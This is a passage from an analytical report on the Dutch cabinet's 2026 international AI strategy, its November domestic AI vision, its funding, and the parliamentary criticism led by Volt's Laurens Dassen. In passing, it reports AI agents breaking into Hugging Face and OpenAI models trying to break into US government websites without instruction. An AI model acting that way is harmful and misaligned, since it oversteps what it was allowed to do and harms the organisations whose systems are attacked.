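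This division makes sense for routine work. The Ministry of Defence knows most about military AI, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs knows most about European industrial projects. Problems arise when a decision affects several ministries at once. For example, a country may be a promising market for Dutch AI but also use AI to monitor its citizens. The cabinet has promised to weigh the different interests together, but each has its own ministry to defend it.

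The council of ministers can settle a dispute over who speaks for the Netherlands at an OECD meeting, but the process is slow. The country already has an ambassador-at-large for cyber and security who could take on the coordination, but the strategy does not mention that post.

### Training diplomats

The cabinet considers it essential to invest in the AI knowledge of diplomats and other officials who work internationally. With that knowledge, embassies should be able to defend Dutch positions with authority and spot opportunities for cooperation. Diplomats should also use AI responsibly in their own work and learn from foreign partners how other organisations apply it. The government's AI Competence Centre, which was still being set up in July, will help with the details.

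The strategy does not specify how many people will receive training, what they will learn or who will pay. A short course could teach a trade attaché enough to introduce a Dutch AI company to investors, but not enough for talks on how to test a frontier model, where the other side may send engineers. Diplomats also change posts every few years and take their knowledge with them, so the ministries need some permanent specialists.

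The government does not yet know how best to organise that expertise. Aerdts promised to inform the House once the cabinet had finished its review.

### A progress report every two years

The cabinet will send the House a written progress report that the Dutch text calls *tweejaarlijks*, which normally means once every two years (twice a year would be *halfjaarlijks*). If the period runs from publication, the first report is due around July 2028 and the second in 2030, after the Dutch EU presidency.

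The cabinet also plans to use these reports to check its goals and assumptions against new developments in technology and world politics. Two years is a long time to wait for such a check. Within five months of the strategy's publication, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and Prime Minister Jetten had signed two international statements that went further than the strategy. The cabinet promises to keep monitoring technological developments in the meantime, and MPs can ask questions at any time.

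A report every two years would be more useful if it had something to measure, but the strategy has no targets and few dates.

### How much of the strategy is new?

Counted sentence by sentence, the twelve action lines contain 42 commitments, of which seven are new. The rule behind these figures is as follows:

- **Commitment:** a sentence in which the cabinet states what the Netherlands does or will do. Sentences that only add a reason, a detail, an intended effect or a criterion do not count.
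- **New action:** the cabinet takes the initiative, builds something, or announces that it will do something it did not do before or did less of.
- **To be explored:** the cabinet uses the verb *verkennen* (explore).
- **Continued work:** everything else, including promises to "strengthen" or "promote" something, because these verbs usually refer to work that has already begun.

| Goal | New | Continued | To be explored | Total |
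|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness (1.1–1.4) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Sovereignty (2.1–2.4) | 4 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Responsible and safe use (3.1–3.4) | 3 | 14 | 2 | 19 |
| **Total** | **7** | **32** | **3** | **42** |

Dutch membership of the Sustainable AI Coalition is an example of continued work, and compute governance is one of the matters the cabinet will only explore. The seven new actions are:

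1. take the initiative in strengthening and coordinating the EU's external action on AI (2.1)
2. give embassies more knowledge of AI (2.2)
3. talk to AI companies more than before (2.2)
4. use the EU presidency in 2029 to anchor the EU's external AI policy (2.3)
5. start joint research into responsible military AI (3.1)
6. build an international AI Standards and Policy Network (3.2)
7. seek a connection with the international network that tests advanced models (3.3)

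The rule depends on the cabinet's wording, which can be misleading. Securing access to advanced AI counts as continued work because the cabinet writes in the present tense that the Netherlands "works" on this with EU partners, although such access had only recently become a priority. A more generous reader could reclassify four or five continued commitments as new, but continued work would still make up well over half of the total.

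A strategy can still be useful if it brings existing work together, and the cabinet had promised the House one vision rather than a list of new projects. But the lack of new actions under competitiveness is striking, because the government has more money for this goal outside the strategy than for any of the others.

The new actions mostly require staff time. Talking to companies or preparing for a presidency costs little compared with a supercomputer, so the ministries can probably pay for it from their existing budgets. The military research and the standards network need researchers and organisers for several years, and are more likely to stall without dedicated funding.

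### The domestic vision of November 2026

On 6 November the Dutch cabinet sent the House its plans for AI at home, under the title "Choosing AI for everyone". The 28-page letter has three aims, according to IO+:

- develop and use AI responsibly, with attention to ethics, transparency and the effects on people
- secure access to advanced AI without depending on a handful of foreign companies
- steer the transition to AI in line with public values such as safety and fundamental rights

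The first two aims largely repeat the July strategy. The third is more domestic and covers topics like AI literacy and the effects of AI on work. The cabinet also wants to ask the public in 2027 and 2028 which uses of AI are acceptable, since some may be technically possible but undesirable.

For the July strategy, the cabinet chose sectors in which the Netherlands already excels internationally. For the November vision, it chose five in which economic opportunities and social problems overlap: healthcare, energy, food production, security and high tech. This is why energy is only on the vision's list and logistics only on the strategy's.

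The vision also names the middle powers the Netherlands wants to work with and mentions Dutch membership of Pax Silica, neither of which appeared in the July strategy. It adds practical measures for goals that the strategy describes only in general terms. Government bodies will buy AI together more often to share the development costs, which could give European suppliers larger orders. A planned action programme for digital resilience and an initiative called Prometheus, which develops AI for cybersecurity, should help against the attacks that action line 3.4 deals with internationally.

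### The €120 million

Gore-Langton pointed out that the only funding figure in the vision is the €120 million the cabinet had already set aside in September for a European AI project. The cabinet wrote that infrastructure, talent and research needed more "targeted and structural investment", but did not say how much.

*Kabinet steekt 120 miljoen euro in industriële ai* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the money is in the 2027 budget of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The money is meant for companies that take part in IPCEI-AI, an EU programme for industrial AI. In an IPCEI, or "important project of common European interest", the European Commission allows governments to give companies more state aid than the normal rules permit, provided that several countries take part and the benefits spread beyond those companies.

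The €120 million therefore contributes to action line 1.1, on joint investment, and should help Dutch companies develop AI for industry. Judging by the budget, it does not fund the separate Frontier AI initiative, so it does little for the cabinet's aim of securing access to top-level models. The ministry can start spending it once parliament has approved the 2027 budget.

AI could also benefit from other government funding. In June the government made €185 million available to replace the current national supercomputer, Snellius, and it would prefer to order the new machine in Europe (Monterie, 2026, *Kabinet trekt 185 miljoen euro uit voor nieuwe nationale supercomputer*). It also has a talent strategy that gives universities room to recruit international students in fields the cabinet considers important. AI is one of its four focus areas (Advalvas, 2026, *AI kan het onderwijs verbeteren,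 denkt premier Jetten*).

| Purpose | Amount | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in IPCEI-AI | €120 million | All of it |
| New national supercomputer | €185 million | Not specified |
| Talent strategy | €154 million a year | Not specified |
| National Investment Institution | About €6.6 billion in capital | Not specified |

These sums cannot simply be added up, because one is an annual amount and the largest is capital that the state expects to get back. None is intended for diplomacy, the standards network or the military research, so most of the domestic money supports the strategy's economic goal and hardly any supports the third goal, responsible and safe use.

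### An innovation agency and an investment institution

The cabinet expects two new bodies to give Dutch technology companies better access to capital. The National Agency for Disruptive Innovation (NADI) will look for technological breakthroughs that help solve major social problems. The National Investment Institution (NII) will invest in companies that have outgrown innovation subsidies but are still too risky for many private investors. A successful AI company could move from NADI to the NII.

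The NII has the clearest finances. In June, Aerdts mentioned a capital injection of €3 billion to €5 billion. In late September, the cabinet approved an institution with about €6.6 billion in core capital, which can open in 2028 (Monterie, 2026, *Nationale Investeringsinstelling krijgt 6,6 miljard startgeld*). Digitalisation and AI form one of its four domains. If the capital were split evenly, which the cabinet has not promised, that domain would get about €1.65 billion, almost fourteen times the sum for IPCEI-AI.

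The cabinet wants its capital injection into the NII to leave the government's budget balance unchanged, so the NII has to aim for a positive return. It can then use the proceeds of one investment to pay for the next. Aerdts wrote that the return can be lower than a private investor would demand, which leaves some room for risk. An AI company that needs years of research before it earns anything may still not qualify.

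NADI is supposed to take larger risks. Aerdts conceded that it could not do so effectively if it had to earn back everything it spent, and the cabinet was still working on its funding rules. This partly addresses an objection from Volt leader Laurens Dassen, who wants both bodies exempted from having to earn their money back.

Neither body can help a company quickly. The NII will open almost two years after the strategy appeared, and Dutch AI firms that need to expand before then will have to rely on private investors or existing schemes.

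### What the cabinet put off until 2027

In early 2027, the cabinet is due to deliver its estimate of how much computing power the Netherlands needs, its plan for the AI factory in Groningen and its plans for data centres.

In the July strategy, the Netherlands promised to work for more AI infrastructure in the EU, but the delay makes it hard to negotiate about shared facilities because the government does not yet know how much capacity Dutch users need. The cabinet also decided in March not to reserve money for a gigafactory, about a year before it expects to know the country's needs. At the September budget debate, Jetten nevertheless said it was important to invest more in AI infrastructure, for example by building AI factories.

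There is a reasonable argument for taking more time over data centres, because they use water and the Dutch grid is already crowded. A hasty promise to the EU could lead to years of local opposition. The argument for delaying the estimate of computing power is weaker, because the estimate doesn't commit the government to anything.

### Is Dutch AI policy too fragmented and too slow?

Dassen is the most persistent critic in the House. On 18 June, two weeks before the strategy appeared, he published an *initiatiefnota*, a policy paper that an MP can submit for debate without drafting a bill. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* describes the cabinet's response to AI as "too fragmented, too non-committal and too slow".

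His evidence includes a count of motions in the House, which has recently voted on about 25 a year about AI, just over half a percent of the total. Of the 69 he classified, 40 were mainly about opportunities and 29 expressed some concern, but only eight called for regulation. He also found the term *kunstmatige intelligentie* (artificial intelligence) only twice in the coalition agreement, compared with 31 mentions of asylum.

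These figures show how little attention MPs paid to AI, but they are weak evidence about government policy, which depends more on laws and budgets than on motions. The count for the coalition agreement is probably also too low, because its plans for AI compute and an AI factory suggest that the parties used the abbreviation "AI" elsewhere in the text.

Dassen's paper contains 17 proposals. Several concern the same subjects as the international strategy, but go much further:

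- **A worldwide coalition on AI.** It would ban systems that pose too great a risk to human dignity and agree on a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons.
- **Verification in AI chips.** Scientists and companies such as ASML would develop a way to check where and how chips are used, so that countries can see whether others keep to an agreement.
- **Exclusion from the European market.** Companies that persistently ignore European AI law would lose access to it.
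- **A share in a gigafactory.** The cabinet would reverse its decision and find money for the European programme.

The chip proposal is a concrete form of the compute governance that the cabinet only wants to explore. It would use the Dutch position in the chip industry for safety as well as trade. But chip designers such as Nvidia would have to build the mechanism into their products, and the Netherlands cannot compel them on its own.

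In its reply of 25 September, *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), the cabinet agreed with Dassen that AI's effects on the economy and society would only grow. It wanted to use the opportunities while keeping control over those effects. In June, Aerdts had already rejected his call for an emergency European summit, arguing that EU ministers discuss AI regularly and that three European AI summits were planned for October and November.

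The July strategy only partly answers Dassen's complaints that policy is fragmented, non-committal and slow. It reduces fragmentation by bringing the government's international work together in one document, but leaves every ministry in charge of its own share. The complaint that policy is non-committal still applies to a text with 32 continued commitments and three explorations. The cabinet presented the strategy more than two years after the House asked for it.

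The domestic vision published in November contained no new money, and the cabinet itself wrote that more investment was needed. Dassen told the broadcaster NOS that the vision was "a toothless tiger" and that AI could not be a top priority without a budget. But the government does have money for AI in other budgets, and the NII could eventually invest far more than the €120 million. Dassen's own plans would also be expensive. The consultancy Ecorys had assumed a state contribution of roughly €700 million for a gigafactory, and Dassen wants to spend the revenue from his proposed AI tax on retraining workers.

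Like Dassen, several ICT trade associations want faster action. In September they complained that the Jetten cabinet had put digitalisation and sovereignty high on its agenda but had carried out very little (Monterie, 2026, in *Ict-branche*). Their members would benefit from more government spending, and the cabinet had been in office for less than seven months.

The **National AI Delta Plan**, published in 2025, makes a similar case from outside parliament and gives concrete recommendations. Its name recalls the defences the Netherlands built after the 1953 flood. In *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), the cabinet responded to both the plan and *Europe2031*, a scenario of what could happen if Europe's AI strategy is not ambitious enough or falls behind events. The cabinet summarised their shared message as a call for the Netherlands and Europe to act now if they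 want to remain in control of their own future.

The cabinet published this reply on the same day as its vision, but had no new money to back it up.

### Why there is no separate AI council

In a committee debate on 25 June, Dassen asked for a council of ministers that would deal only with AI and could decide quickly. The cabinet rejected this five days later. Dassen's paper proposes a different council, made up of experts from research and practice who would advise the government.

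Aerdts saw no point in a second group with similar aims, because digitalisation and AI already fall under a ministerial taskforce on future prosperity and the business climate. The taskforce was working on an industry programme for digital services and AI and on a strategy for attracting talent, and had recently brought companies and experts together to discuss the sector.

This is a good answer for economic policy, because a new council would have included many of the same ministers and taken up more of their time. It is less convincing for the international strategy, since the taskforce's known work on AI is economic, while much of the strategy covers security, human rights and military AI. The council of ministers handled the strategy through a different group, its sub-council for defence and security.

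AI policy therefore passes through at least two groups of ministers with different priorities. This can work if the same officials prepare both groups' meetings, and the central coordination promised in July would help with that. The cabinet could provide this coordination by appointing a senior official with a small staff, which would be cheaper than a council and would create the single point of contact that the Advisory Council on International Affairs had asked for.

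### What the House has done since July

As of early December, the House does not appear to have debated the July strategy or voted on a motion about it. This is unusual for a document that almost every party had asked for in 2024. MPs have instead discussed AI in response to incidents and as part of broader debates.

The most prominent occasion was the general debate on the budget in September, when party leaders question the prime minister. On the first day, Henri Bontenbal, the leader of the CDA, supported Dassen's idea of looking seriously at new rules for AI (Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026)). Bontenbal's support matters more than most MPs' because the CDA is in the coalition.

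Ten days later, after news that OpenAI models had tried to break into American government websites without being told to, Dassen said he still saw too little urgency in the cabinet. EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) reported that The Hague had dismissed his concerns on the first day of the debate. But Jetten backed Dassen's proposal for a safety institute on the second day.

On 3 November a large majority of the House also supported a motion by the D66 MP Ilana Rooderkerk for a national AI strategy for vocational and higher education. Under this strategy, students should learn to think critically, check sources and recognise disinformation. Only the far-right parties FVD and PVV voted against the motion, according to Bergshoeff (2026), in *Tweede Kamer wil landelijke AI-strategie voor mbo en hoger onderwijs*.

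MPs could hold the cabinet to its international plans before 2028 by asking for a yearly report, or for a list showing which ministry is responsible for each of the twelve action lines and how much it can spend on that line.
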